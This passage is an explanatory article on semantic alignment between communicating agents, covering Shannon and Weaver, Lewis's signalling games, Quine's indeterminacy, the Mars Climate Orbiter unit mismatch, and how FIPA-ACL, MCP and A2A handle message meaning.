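# Semantic alignment between communicating agents

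## Signals, meanings and what counts as understanding

Semantic alignment is how compatibly agents interpret the signals they exchange. A signal, or message, is the form that passes from a sender to a receiver, such as a spoken word, a number in a data record or a lantern in a church tower. The agents may be people, animals, computer programs or LLM agents, which are large language models that act through tools and messages. Their interpretations can differ and still be compatible, as long as they lead to acceptable actions in every case the task presents. The term is narrower than "alignment" in AI safety, which usually concerns whether an AI system pursues the goals people intend.

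### Shannon's exclusion and Weaver's levels

The modern theory of communication began with the engineer Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which left meaning out. Shannon defined the fundamental problem as reproducing at one point a message selected at another. He granted that messages frequently have meaning, but wrote that "these semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". This is because the designer of a telegraph line does not know which message a customer will choose, so the line has to work for every possible message. The design depends on how many possible messages there are and how probable each is. When all are equally likely, the information in a choice is the base-2 logarithm of their number, so a choice among 16 messages amounts to 4 bits.

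Warren Weaver's *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949) shows how far the technical sense of "information" departs from ordinary usage. Suppose there are only two possible messages, the text of the King James Bible and the word "Yes". A single relay, open for one and closed for the other, can send either, and the choice conveys one bit of information.

To communicate, Shannon's sender and receiver must already agree on the probabilities of the messages, the code that turns messages into bits, and the code that protects the bits against noise, according to *A Theory of Semantic Communication* (Shao, Cao and Gündüz, 2022). They don't need to agree on what any message refers to.

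Weaver brought meaning back in as one of three levels of communication problem. The technical problem is how accurately the symbols are transmitted, the semantic problem is how precisely they convey the desired meaning, and the effectiveness problem is how well the received meaning produces the desired conduct. If static turns "arriving on the 9th" into "arriving on the 5th", the failure is technical. Shao and colleagues illustrate a semantic failure with a farmer who remarks to his grandchild that the apple looks good. The grandchild hears every word but thinks of a phone. It would be a failure of effectiveness if the farmer was hoping for help with the picking and the grandchild knew which apple he meant but carried on playing.

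A technical failure need not cause a semantic one. In another of their examples, Bob says that Carol does not like carrots, and Ted passes this on to Alice as "Carol dislikes carrots". They hold that the meaning survives the change in wording. The two statements are not strictly equivalent, since someone indifferent to carrots neither likes nor dislikes them, but the difference is harmless if Alice only wants to know whether to cook carrots for Carol. Weaver had allowed for such cases by asking only for a "satisfactorily close approximation" between the intended meaning and the receiver's interpretation, though he did not say how to measure closeness.

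Weaver sketched an extension of Shannon's diagram with a box for "semantic noise", distortions of meaning that the source does not intend but that reach the destination. He expected such additions to be minor, but later work suggests that he was too hopeful. *Compatibility among Diversity* (2013), by the computer scientist Brendan Juba, opens with a misunderstanding, the unit mix-up behind the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter. Juba adds to the sender and receiver an environment in which the communication is supposed to achieve something. His theory relies on sensing, an agent's ability to tell from what it observes whether the communication is reaching its goal. It goes directly from Weaver's technical level to effectiveness, skipping the semantic level, because Juba sees no grounds for assuming that a precise mapping from symbols to meanings exists.

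### The signalling game

If engineers do not supply the meanings of signals, the everyday answer is that convention does. The philosopher W. V. Quine had attacked this answer. He argued that conventions are agreements, but nobody remembers agreeing on the words of their language, and the first speakers would have needed a language to reach such an agreement. David Lewis replied in *Convention* (1969) that a convention needs no agreement. It needs a recurring problem in which people want to coordinate their actions, and a regular way of doing so that each person follows because they expect the others to.

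Lewis took an example of convention from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio. For years the telephone exchange there cut off local calls after three minutes. To resume, one person had to call back while the other waited, and it became the habit for the original caller to do so. Having the other person call back would have worked almost as well. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still describes Lewis's account as arguably the received view in philosophy.

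Lewis treated signals in the same way, and his example was the lantern code of the American Revolution. The sexton of the Old North Church in Boston can see which way the British army is leaving but can do nothing except hang lanterns. Paul Revere can see the lanterns and organise the defence. The game that describes their position has these parts:

- a set of states of the world, S, from which chance picks a state s with probability p(s);
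- a set of signals, M;
- a set of actions, A;
- a sender rule σ, which assigns a signal to each state;
- a receiver rule ρ, which assigns an action to each signal;
- a payoff u(s, a), the same for both players, which depends on the state and the action.

The sender sees s and sends σ(s); the receiver sees only that signal and performs ρ(σ(s)). Their average payoff is

U(σ, ρ) = Σ p(s) · u(s, ρ(σ(s))), summed over all states s.

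The payoff u does not depend directly on the signal, so if both players swap the signals in the same way, their payoffs stay the same. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, identifies this symmetry as the reason meaning in the game is purely conventional.

In the smallest interesting case, the British come by land or by sea with equal probability. The sexton hangs one lantern or two, and Revere guards the road or the shore. Both men score 1 if Revere guards the right one and 0 otherwise. The sexton has two rules that use a different number of lanterns for land and sea, and Revere has two rules that make his choice depend on the number he sees. The four combinations of these rules score as follows.

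| | Revere: one → road, two → shore | Revere: one → shore, two → road |
|---|---|---|
| **Sexton: land → one, sea → two** | 1 | 0 |
| **Sexton: land → two, sea → one** | 0 | 1 |

Lewis called the two combinations that give a payoff of 1 "signalling systems". They are equally good, and each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither man could gain by changing his rule alone.

If the sexton follows the code in the top row and Revere follows the code in the right-hand column, Revere is wrong every time. When the British march out by land, the sexton hangs one lantern and Revere guards the shore. When they leave by boat, the sexton hangs two and Revere guards the road. Each player also has two rules that ignore what he sees, such as always hanging one lantern or always guarding the road. Any combination that includes such a rule has a payoff of one half, so the mismatched pair do worse than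 they would if Revere ignored the lanterns.

The syntax, meaning the rules for which signals are well formed and how they combine, does not reveal the fault, because one lantern and two lanterns are proper signals under either code. The quantity of information does not reveal it either. Skyrms points out that the signals of a mismatched pair can carry as much information as those of a perfectly matched one. An onlooker who knew the sexton's rule could tell the British route from the lanterns, and one who knew Revere's rule could predict where he would go. Neither rule is defective in itself. Either man can fix the mismatch by switching rules, but if both switch at once they are mismatched again.

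People can develop a shared code without discussing it. In *David Lewis in the Lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues seated students at computers in groups of twelve, with six senders and six receivers who were randomly paired again in each of 60 rounds. The sender saw one of two symbols and chose one of two signals. The receiver saw the signal and guessed the symbol, and the students' pay depended on their decisions. Groups quickly developed conventions in this simple game, but were less likely to do so when there were three symbols, or when one of two symbols was more common than the other. If one symbol appears 90 per cent of the time, a receiver who ignores the signals and always guesses that symbol will be right nine times in ten, so a high score doesn't prove that the signals mean anything to anyone. The students also had unusually generous help, because the computer showed them the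 symbol, the signal and the guess after every round.

A code does not require much intelligence either. Skyrms reports a proof that, with two equally likely states, a sender and receiver who simply become more inclined to repeat whatever has worked will arrive at a signalling system with probability one.

### Internal meaning and interpretation in use

The sender-receiver game represents interpretation, or what an agent takes a signal to stand for, only through two rules: when the sender sends the signal and how the receiver responds. It leaves out internal meaning, the private state or representation that an agent connects with the signal. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020) note in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* that Lewis took beliefs and intentions for granted and that Skyrms later dropped them, so the same model covers organisms with little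 or no psychology. The model can still be applied to agents with minds. The state the sender responds to might be what a speaker wants to convey, and the receiver's action might be drawing a conclusion about it.

Internal meanings can differ without harm. Two lanterns may make the sexton picture boats and Revere think of the ride ahead, and the defence still goes to the right place. A harder question, which the shared rules leave undecided, is whether two lanterns mean "they are coming by sea" or "guard the shore". Both readings fit the table. Planer and Godfrey-Smith report Lewis's suggestion that the answer depends on who has discretion. The signal is a report if the receiver decides what to do in light of it, and a command if the sender decides. In the two-by-two game neither has any discretion, so the question has no answer there. It would have one on a night when a storm made the shore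 impassable to everyone, because Revere could do something more useful if he had received a report, but might still guard the shore if he had received an order.

In conversation, people rely heavily on common ground, the information they believe they share, to work out what a speaker means. If a farmer and a grandchild are both looking at an apple tree, they will seldom be unsure whether "apple" means the fruit or the phone.

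### Misunderstanding, lying and conflict

Suppose Revere sees three lanterns. His rule has no entry for three, so he knows that he does not know what they mean, and he can send someone across to ask. This is non-understanding. In a misunderstanding, or misinterpretation, the receiver assigns the signal an interpretation that the sender did not intend. This happened with the mismatched codes, where Revere had an answer and so had no reason to ask. Both parties may fail to notice a misunderstanding, particularly if their codes differ only in part. For example, with three states and three signals, two codes can agree about one state and swap the signals for the other two. If the pair encounters only the first state, every exchange will succeed.

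A sender cannot always find out whether a receiver has understood by asking. Weaver imagined a Mr. Y who asks "Do you now understand me?" and a Mr. X who replies "Certainly, I do", though Mr. X may have misunderstood the question. For readers who found this silly, he offered the same exchange with the question in Polish and the answer in Japanese. The reply is feedback, meaning any evidence the sender receives about how the receiver interpreted a signal or what the signal caused, but it comes through the same medium that is in doubt. Weaver thought that more talk alone could never completely remove the doubt in finite time. He thought the difficulty stays tolerable because people have learned some words through what they do with them. For example, it does not take long to make the word for "yes" clear in any language.

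Lying is a different kind of failure, and it depends on being understood. Lewis observed that a man who lies in Welsh is still using Welsh, although he breaks the convention of the language. If a sexton paid by the British hangs one lantern while the boats are loading, he needs Revere to read it as "by land". An honest sexton who had learned the code the wrong way round would hang the same lantern, so the signal alone cannot show which man sent it. They differ in what they expect Revere to do, and this may become apparent when somebody explains the code again, because the honest man will correct his signals. The liar also has to lie sparingly, because if he always hung one lantern for the sea route and Revere caught on, one lantern would mean "by sea".

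Sender and receiver also don't have to want the same things. Planer and Godfrey-Smith cite the warning that American police give to suspects, that anything they say can be used against them. A suspect who stays silent for that reason isn't worried about being misunderstood. Opposed interests can instead make a sender unwilling to send anything informative. In a computer search of hundreds of thousands of three-state games, Godfrey-Smith and a colleague found that the degree of common interest strongly predicted whether a game had an equilibrium with informative signals. But a few games had such an equilibrium even though sender and receiver ranked the actions in opposite orders in every state. Informative signals do appear to be impossible at equilibrium when one side's gain is always the other's loss, although Planer and Godfrey-Smith knew of no proof.

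The distinction between understanding a message and trusting its sender also applies to machines. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) puts building a shared language and overcoming mistrust and deception under communication, but its driving examples involve different problems. In one, a self-driving car cannot interpret a police officer's wave. In another, a car understands that a neighbouring car wants to cross its lane, but may not make room without a commitment that the neighbour will keep moving, because the neighbour might stay there.

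## Why a shared format does not fix meaning

The sexton and Paul Revere could fail to communicate every time while using only valid signals. Their code of one or two lanterns has hardly any syntax. Modern formats have grammars, data types and rules about which message may follow which, and these exclude many misinterpretations. But some can remain however many formal rules the agents share.

### The argument from syntax

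The argument has three premises:

1. A channel delivers forms, such as sounds, characters or bits.
2. Syntax constrains the relations among forms: which are well formed, how they combine, and which ones an agent may derive from others.
3. More than one interpretation can satisfy all of these constraints.

It follows that two agents can transmit every message without error, parse it correctly, and still interpret it differently.

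A receiver can check very reliably whether a message has arrived unchanged. The sender attaches a checksum, a number calculated from the bits of the message, and the receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. The receiver cannot check in the same way whether it interprets the message as the sender does, because the message does not contain the sender's interpretation.

The second premise is nearly a definition. Rules of inference count as syntax because a program can apply them by matching the shapes of expressions, even though people usually reason by thinking about what the words mean. For example, a program can derive "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P" without any information about what P and Q stand for.

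The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which a simple case from digital electronics illustrates. Suppose a circuit's output voltage is high only when both of its inputs are high. If engineers let a high voltage stand for "true", the circuit is an AND gate. If they let a low voltage stand for "true", the same circuit is an OR gate, because its output is low whenever at least one input is low. Hardware designers use both conventions. Every law of Boolean algebra still holds after the change, as long as one swaps "and" with "or" and "true" with "false" throughout. Someone with only the wiring diagram and the laws could not tell which convention the designer intended.

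The conclusion is really about evidence. Let S be the hypothesis that two agents interpret their signals in the same way, and D the hypothesis that they differ in a way that respects all the formal rules. Their messages are equally likely to pass a format check in either case:

P(pass | S) / P(pass | D) = 1.

By Bayes' theorem, a passed check therefore leaves the odds between S and D unchanged. It can still rule out cruder mismatches, since the check fails if, for example, a program expects a date and receives a paragraph of prose. This does not mean that hypotheses like D are often true, which depends on how the agents acquired their interpretations.

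### Left and right

Suppose that a dispatch program sends directions to a delivery robot. They share every formal rule for "left" and "right", but whoever built the robot connected the two words to the wrong sides. The rules include these:

- one thing is left of another exactly when the other is right of it;
- if the first of three things is left of the second, and the second is left of the third, then the first is left of the third;
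- a left turn and a right turn cancel out, in either order;
- two left turns leave a traveller facing the same way as two right turns.

If "left" and "right" are swapped throughout this list, every resulting rule already follows from the original ones. Swapping the words in every line of a proof from these rules therefore gives an equally good proof of the mirrored statement. So if the dispatcher sends the facts that the bakery is left of the bank and the bank is left of the church, both agents conclude that the bakery is left of the church, even though the robot's map is the mirror image of the dispatcher's. Neither agent can discover this mismatch by reasoning.

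If a robot and its dispatcher use "left" and "right" in opposite senses, a single turn will reveal the mismatch to anyone watching. The dispatcher tells the robot to turn left at the junction, and it goes right. The robot will truthfully report, in its own terms, that it turned left, so the dispatcher may need evidence that doesn't depend on the swapped words, such as a satellite position or a complaint from a customer whose parcel has not arrived.

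One could add a rule that east is on the right of anyone who faces north, but the robot can satisfy it by swapping east and west as well, which keeps its mistake consistent. Adding that the sun rises in the east would expose the mistake, but only if the robot can look for the sun in the morning.

*The Ambidextrous Universe* (1964), by Martin Gardner, discusses an extreme version called the Ozma problem. The problem is how to explain "left" to the inhabitants of a distant planet by radio pulses alone, if there is no lopsided object that both they and we can see. Until the 1950s physicists believed that the laws of nature did not distinguish left from right, which would have made this impossible. Then Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues found that cobalt-60 nuclei, lined up in a magnetic field, emit more electrons in one direction than in the opposite one. People could now send instructions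 for the experiment and define "left" by its result, though the listeners would have to carry out the experiment to learn what the word meant.

### Indeterminacy of translation

Quine, whose attack on convention Lewis had set out to answer, thought that even unlimited observation would leave some differences of interpretation unsettled. In *Word and Object* (1960) he imagined a linguist who has to translate an unknown language without a dictionary or an interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word might instead mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing does not rule these out, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and at a stage of it. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but must first translate "is the same as". A linguist who translates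 that phrase as "belongs with" can still take "gavagai" to mean "undetached rabbit part".

Quine extended his argument from such cases to whole languages. He held that linguists could write two translation manuals that each fit everything the speakers are disposed to say in any circumstances, but give incompatible translations of many sentences. The evidence he allowed was the speakers' readiness to assent to or dissent from a sentence under given stimulation, which he called the sentence's stimulus meaning. He also held that neither manual would be wrong, because there is no further fact for either to get wrong.

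Noam Chomsky objected that this is the ordinary predicament of science, in which more than one theory always fits the data. Quine replied that translation is worse off, because the choice between the manuals would still be open even if all the facts of physics were settled. Philosophers have not settled the dispute, but communicating agents can mostly ignore it. The robot with the swapped words goes the wrong way, whereas someone whose "gavagai" means "undetached rabbit part" hunts rabbits just as everyone else does. If two interpretations would never lead the agents to act differently, they produce acceptable actions whenever a shared interpretation would, and so they are compatible. The dangerous mismatches are those in which the agents have behaved alike so far but would act differently in a situation that has not yet come up.

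### The Mars Climate Orbiter

In September 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft because of a mismatch between two computer programs. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) describes the sequence of events. Lockheed Martin Astronautics built the orbiter and ran its systems from Denver, while the Jet Propulsion Laboratory navigated it. The orbiter controlled its orientation with flywheels. Sunlight pressing on its lopsided solar array gradually built up momentum in these wheels, and the orbiter fired small thrusters to remove that momentum. Each firing also changed the orbiter's course slightly.

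On the ground, a program called SM_FORCES, for "small forces", processed the data from each firing and wrote the results to the Angular Momentum Desaturation file. Among other quantities, the file recorded impulse, which is force multiplied by time. The navigation software used the file to calculate how far the firing had altered the course. The written interface specification required newton-seconds, and the navigators assumed the file used them, but SM_FORCES produced pound-seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so for an impulse of 44.5 newton-seconds the program would write 10, which the navigation software would treat as 10 newton-seconds. The software therefore underestimated the effect of every firing by a factor of about 4.45.

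Each error was small, but the firings came 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected. The last course correction, on 15 September, should have brought the orbiter to within 226 kilometres of Mars at closest approach. Over the next week the navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and about an hour before arrival it was as low as 110. The orbiter could survive an approach as low as 80 kilometres, but when the navigators repeated the calculation with the right units after the loss, they got 57 kilometres.

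For the first four months of the flight, the navigators could not use the files because of several format errors and mistakes in the data on the spacecraft's orientation. They worked from emails announcing each firing while others repaired the files. Correctly formatted files began to arrive in April 1999, but within a week it was apparent that their contents underestimated the effect of the firings.

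A number of pound-seconds looks just like a number of newton-seconds. The error would also have passed any test that only compared the impulses with one another. Like exchanging left and right, dividing every impulse by 4.45 preserves all the relations within the set. The largest firing is still the largest, the ratios are the same, and the total still equals the sum of the entries. Finding the error requires comparing the impulses with a quantity obtained in another way. The navigators could track the spacecraft's motion through the Doppler shift of its radio signal, but this measures speed only along the line of sight from Earth, and most of the thrust acted at right angles to that line. The velocity changes calculated by the software on board offered a better comparison, since they were correct, in metric units, and routinely sent to Earth. The navigation team did not know this until long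 after launch, and the investigators thought that an early comparison might have uncovered the problem.

The specification had fixed the meaning of the orbiter's numbers, and the people on both sides knew what a newton-second was, but one program departed from the specification. The orbiter is therefore an imperfect example of the argument from syntax. NASA (2009) later attributed the loss to the verification process, which had not confirmed that the software met its requirements. The case supports a narrower and more useful conclusion, that successfully reading a file for months is no evidence that the reader and the writer agree about its units.

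### Whether rich structure can single out one interpretation

One objection is that real languages are much less symmetrical than a list of rules about left and right. English speakers also use "right" to mean "correct" and "left" as the past tense of "leave", so swapping the two words throughout a library would be easy to detect. Perhaps a sufficiently rich web of relations can match the world, or another agent's language, in only one way.

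William Rapaport's theory of "syntactic semantics" seems to point in this direction. *What Did You Mean by That?* (Rapaport, 2003) describes semantics as usually the study of how symbols relate to things outside the symbol system. But an agent that thinks about a bee works with an internal representation of the bee. If the agent's words and its representations of things are counted as parts of a single system, then the relations between them are relations among symbols, and studying those is syntax. On this theory, the meaning of an expression for a given agent is its place in the network of all that agent's other expressions.

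Even if this is right about what goes on within one agent, it does not follow that two agents with the same formal rules have the same meanings, and Rapaport does not think they do. No two people have the same network, so on this theory no two people mean quite the same thing by a word. Rapaport quotes Bertrand Russell, who thought this a good thing. Russell's example is that people who have walked along Piccadilly mean something different by the name from people who know it only as an important street in London. If everyone had to mean the same thing, travellers could not tell people at home what they had seen. Rapaport concludes that communicators almost always come close to conveying exactly what they mean but almost never fully succeed. They can ignore small misunderstandings and negotiate over the rest. They would have little to negotiate if shared structure prevented differences in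 meaning.

A mathematical version of the objection is stronger. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Gruber and colleagues (2023) asked when a language can be translated without any bilingual texts. Their motivating case was whale communication. They reasoned that wrong translations tend to produce nonsense, so given a set of candidate translators and a measure of how plausible each English text is, one can pick the translator whose output is most plausible overall. They analysed two simplified models of language, one in which a language describes a network of randomly generated relations between things, and another in which the two languages share a randomly chosen set of texts that count as nonsense. They proved limits on the translation error and checked them on artificial data. The error falls as the language becomes more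 complex and as the two groups of speakers have more in common.

Structure can therefore help a lot in finding the right translation, but the correct translator has to be among the candidates, and the measure of plausibility has to suit what the unknown speakers talk about. Their limits cover how much text is needed, but not how long a computer would take to search through the candidates. The result also depends on randomness, because large random networks almost never contain symmetries. The robot's rules do contain one, since swapping "left" and "right" leaves them unchanged. Both translations of its messages are equally plausible, and more text of the same kind will not show which is correct.

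The mathematician Max Newman pointed out the need for a restricted set of candidate interpretations in 1928, when he objected to Russell's theory that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world. He argued that if we may freely choose which relations the structure refers to, any collection with enough members has that structure. For example, any ten objects fit a description of ten people and who is taller than whom, if "taller" can stand for any ordering we like. Structure therefore narrows the options only for agents who already agree to some extent on which interpretations are worth considering. Two LLM agents trained on much the same text probably agree on many of them. Their shared training helps least with the parts of a message that have little structure, such as a bare number in a field.

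### Units, types and ontologies

Another, more practical objection is that the meaning can be written into the format. A file can give a unit next to every number. A programming language can treat newton-seconds and pound-seconds as different data types and prevent programs from adding one to the other. Words can be defined in an ontology, which in computing is a formal list of concepts and the relations between them. A travel ontology might define a flight as having a departure airport, an arrival airport and a time with a time zone.

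Such measures prevent many mistakes, but whether they would have saved the orbiter depends on where the label came from. If SM_FORCES had labelled its output "pound-seconds", the navigation software could have converted the values or rejected them. But the specification called for newton-seconds. If the programmers had copied the label from it, the file would have contained the same wrong numbers labelled "newton-seconds", which would have given the navigators more reason to trust them.

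A label is also a signal that has to be interpreted. Both agents must read "newton-second" or "departure airport" in compatible ways, and the same is true of any definition added to explain the label. Rapaport describes the same regress. An agent can understand one set of symbols in terms of another only if it already understands the other. For Rapaport, the regress ends with symbols that the agent understands just through practice in manipulating them, as a schoolchild may solve equations by rule. That may be enough for one agent, but two agents can be equally practised and still have their words swapped, as the robot and the dispatcher do. Between agents, the regress ends in something they do outside the notation. Units of measurement, for example, are dependable largely because laboratories calibrate their instruments against common standards.

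### FIPA-ACL and the sender's beliefs

Designers of software agents tried to standardise meaning well before there were LLM agents. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a non-profit association registered in Geneva and known as FIPA, published an agent communication language called FIPA-ACL. Its library of communicative acts, which FIPA (2002) made a standard in December of that year, defines 22 kinds of message, such as informing, requesting, proposing and refusing. The definitions refer to what the agents believe and intend. For an agent i to inform an agent j that a proposition φ is true, this condition must hold:

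B<sub>i</sub>φ ∧ ¬B<sub>i</sub>(Bif<sub>j</sub>φ ∨ Uif<sub>j</sub>φ).

The first part means that i believes φ. The second means that i does not already believe that j has a firm belief about φ either way (Bif) or a leaning (Uif). The intended effect, B<sub>j</sub>φ, is that j comes to believe φ, though whether it does depends on its trust in the sender. The other acts build on a few basic ones. Accepting a proposal, for instance, means informing the other agent that one intends it to carry out the action.

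Besides setting a format, the standard was meant to define what it is to assert or request something. But while it was still a draft, critics objected that nobody could check whether an agent complied. An agent that sends the message that it is raining complies only if it believes that it is raining, and few programs contain a list labelled "beliefs". Even if two programs had identical lists, the rest of their code might make them act so differently that it would be unclear whether they believed the same things. In practice, an agent would count as compliant if its designer said it was. The sincerity requirement also makes the language a poor fit for bargaining, where the parties cannot assume that they are being sincere with each other.

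The critics' alternative was to define messages by public commitments. A seller's agent that quotes a price would be committed to honouring it if the buyer accepts within a stated time. Anyone with a record of the messages and the sale could check whether it did, without looking inside the program. This is an improvement, because a standard that nobody can test is no help when an exchange goes wrong. But it does not settle what the words in the commitment mean. Two agents can be bound by the same promise to deliver a ton of plums and still disagree about whether a ton is 2,000 pounds or 1,000 kilograms.

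FIPA left the content of messages to separate content languages and ontologies. In one of the standard's examples, the English explanation says that an agent offers to sell 50 boxes of plums for $5. The message itself contains "sell plum 50", a price of 5, and the name of an ontology, "fruit-market". It doesn't mention boxes or dollars, so these have to come from the ontology or from an understanding between the designers.

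The standard did give agents a way to report that they knew they had not understood a message. The only act that every compliant agent had to implement was "not-understood", and in the example an agent uses it to report that it does not recognise the name of an ontology. But an agent that recognised "fruit-market" and took 50 to mean 50 single plums would have no reason to send it.

### MCP and A2A

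The protocols now in use for LLM agents specify less about what messages mean. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, in 2024 to connect language models to outside tools such as databases and booking systems. The Model Context Protocol (2026) requires every message between the model's side and the tool's side to follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a standard way for one program to ask another to run a procedure. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language, a schema that lists the inputs it accepts, and optionally a schema for its output.

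The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a weather tool whose output schema requires the temperature to be a number. The word "celsius" appears only in the field's free-text description. The sample result, 22.5, conforms to the schema, but so would 72.5, which the tool might return if its programmer took the data from an American weather service and forgot to convert it from Fahrenheit. The programmer could set an upper limit of 60 in the schema. That would reject 72.5 but still accept a reading of 20 degrees Fahrenheit, and a cold day would be mistaken for a mild one.

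Unlike the software that navigated the Mars orbiter, an LLM agent can read the description. Its training may also enable it to detect that a reported temperature of 72.5 degrees Celsius in New York is implausible, but the protocol does not require this check.

Names have a similar limit. Two servers may each offer a tool called "search", so the specification recommends that programs that combine their tools tell them apart, for instance by adding a server identifier as a prefix. It advises against relying on the name a server gives itself, since another server may use the same one. A unique prefix prevents a call from going to the wrong tool, but the model still has to work out from the descriptions what each tool searches.

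The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, covers the case in which one agent delegates work to another. According to Rohit Ghumare's guide for programmers, *A2A v1.0* (2026), the current version standardises four things: a card that advertises what an agent can do, a task, the messages about the task, and the artifacts that the task produces. Under the principle that the A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls "opaque execution", agents work together using declared capabilities and exchanged information, without having to share their internal thoughts or plans. This is the reverse of FIPA's approach, and it avoids the objection that nobody can inspect an agent's beliefs. The card describes the agent's purpose in human-readable text, and the sample in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* is "Agent that helps users with recipes and cooking."

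A2A has become stricter about form. Earlier versions tolerated an agent that answered with a quick message and then sent task updates, but version 1.0 treats this as an error. It has no such rule for what messages mean. Ghumare's sample request is for a route from Mountain View to San Francisco airport that avoids tolls. One agent might take this as a ban on toll roads, and another as a preference to drop if the detour would take an hour. Either can return a well-formed route and mark the task as completed. Under the protocol, the working agent reports the "completed" state itself, so it shows only that this agent considers the job done.

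### What the protocols leave to their users

*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, April 2026) compares 18 agent protocols on nine points, three for each of three layers. The communication layer covers the delivery of messages, the syntactic layer their structure, and the semantic layer clarification, shared context and verification. Most of the protocols did well on the first two layers. For the semantic layer, the survey identifies only A2A and the less well-known Agora and PXP as offering fairly explicit support. It gives MCP a cross on all three semantic points. The researchers based the scores on their own reading of the specifications and did not test how well any agents understood each other.

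Their leading example is the instruction "Book a flight to Springfield". A human travel agent would ask whether the customer means Springfield, Illinois, or Springfield, Massachusetts. They argue that MCP would deliver and parse the instruction but has no built-in way to ask that question.

The survey's criticism of MCP is too harsh on this point. In June 2025, the Model Context Protocol (2025) added a way for servers to request more information from users. The July 2026 version, which the Model Context Protocol (2026) announced after the survey appeared, changed how this works. A tool can now stop mid-call and reply that it needs a missing detail or a confirmation, and the model's side repeats the call with the answer attached. A2A has a comparable state for tasks that are waiting for input. A booking tool that finds two Springfields in its list can therefore ask which one the user means.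 But neither protocol requires it to ask if it lists only one or picks the larger without comment, so the agent still has to recognise when a question is needed.

Yuan and colleagues' broader finding holds up better. MCP has no procedure for establishing that "booking a flight" covers the same steps for the model and the tool, for instance whether it includes paying for the ticket. Developers handle this in prompts, adapters between systems and the logic of each application. The researchers regard this as a hidden burden, because each team solves the problem in its own way and the solutions do not carry over. They do not recommend returning to the older languages, whose hand-built ontologies were laborious to maintain and too brittle for open-ended use.

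*The Syntactic-Semantic Internet* (Tatipamula, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the missing layer into the network itself, by wrapping messages in a "semantic envelope" that records the sender's intent, the context, the assumptions and the expected consequences. The paper compares this envelope to the packet format that let incompatible computer networks join into the internet. An envelope could help, since a receiver that knows the purpose of a request can rule out some readings of it. But the comparison fails for error detection. A computer can detect changed bits using only a packet and its checksum, while a receiver may misinterpret the envelope along with the rest of the message. The paper lists "semantic error detection" among the mechanisms such a network would need, and this would require the receiver to draw on something besides the message.

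## How alike two agents' meanings must be

Detecting a semantic error requires a standard for what counts as one. Under the strictest standard, the sender and receiver must attach exactly the same meaning to a signal. Under a looser one, their meanings need only be similar. Under the loosest, their meanings can differ in any way as long as they are compatible for the purpose at hand.

### Identical meanings

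John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), held that words stand for ideas in the speaker's mind and allow communication only if they produce exactly the same ideas in the hearer. The assumption behind this goes back to Aristotle, who thought that people everywhere form the same thoughts and use languages merely as signs for them, as the linguist Jürgen Trabant explains in History and Philosophy of the Language Sciences' *Podcast episode 4* (2020).

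Gottlob Frege argued that shared meanings cannot be ideas, because ideas are private and nobody can compare one person's with another's. In *On Sense and Reference* (1892) he distinguished a person's idea from the sense of an expression, which many people can grasp, and from its reference, the thing it picks out. "The morning star" and "the evening star" differ in sense but both refer to Venus. His best argument for shared senses is that people need them to disagree. If each person had a private Pythagorean theorem, someone who accepted theirs would not contradict someone who rejected theirs. Reasoning from other people's statements also requires shared senses. Suppose one colleague writes that every high-risk case needs a second signature, and another writes that case 12 is high-risk. A reader can infer that case 12 needs a second signature, but only if both colleagues mean the same thing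 by "high-risk".

The main difficulty with requiring identical meanings is that people seem to manage without them, as Locke and Frege both noticed. Locke imagined that a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's. He thought this would make no practical difference, since each man would still tell the flowers apart and name them correctly. Frege allowed that one speaker may think of Aristotle as Plato's pupil and Alexander's teacher, and another as the teacher of Alexander who was born in Stagira. He tolerated this in ordinary language as long as both speakers referred to the same man, but not in a science that proves its results.

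Wilhelm von Humboldt, the Prussian statesman and linguist whose book on the diversity of human languages was published posthumously in 1836, rejected the idea that people must share identical concepts to understand each other. *Avoiding Conflict* (Kabbach and Herbelot, 2021) quotes his remark that people understand one another by touching the same link in each other's chain of ideas, "whereupon matching but not identical concepts are engendered in each". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm von Humboldt*, he denied that states of consciousness can pass from one person to another. He held that a speaker's words only prompt listeners to form their own thoughts, so every understanding is also a non-understanding, and people need dialogue to test and correct it.

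### How much people's meanings vary

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to count the different concepts that people attach to the same word. They recruited 1,799 people online and asked half about ten animals and the other half about ten American politicians. Each participant had one target, such as the penguin, and judged which of two others, such as a chicken and a whale, was more similar to it. The nine other animals form 36 pairs, and each pair came up twice. Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each answer.

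When a question came up again, participants gave the same answer 88 per cent of the time. Agreement between different people averaged 50 per cent, which Marti and colleagues take to mean that two people picked at random are as likely to disagree as to agree. The figure is puzzling. If a share p of participants chooses the chicken and the rest choose the whale, two random participants agree with probability

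p² + (1 − p)²,

which is never below one half. An average of 50 per cent would require an almost even split on every question, and the lowest value in the reported range, 33 per cent, would be impossible. The researchers must have used some other measure of agreement, so the gap between 88 and 50 may not compare like with like.

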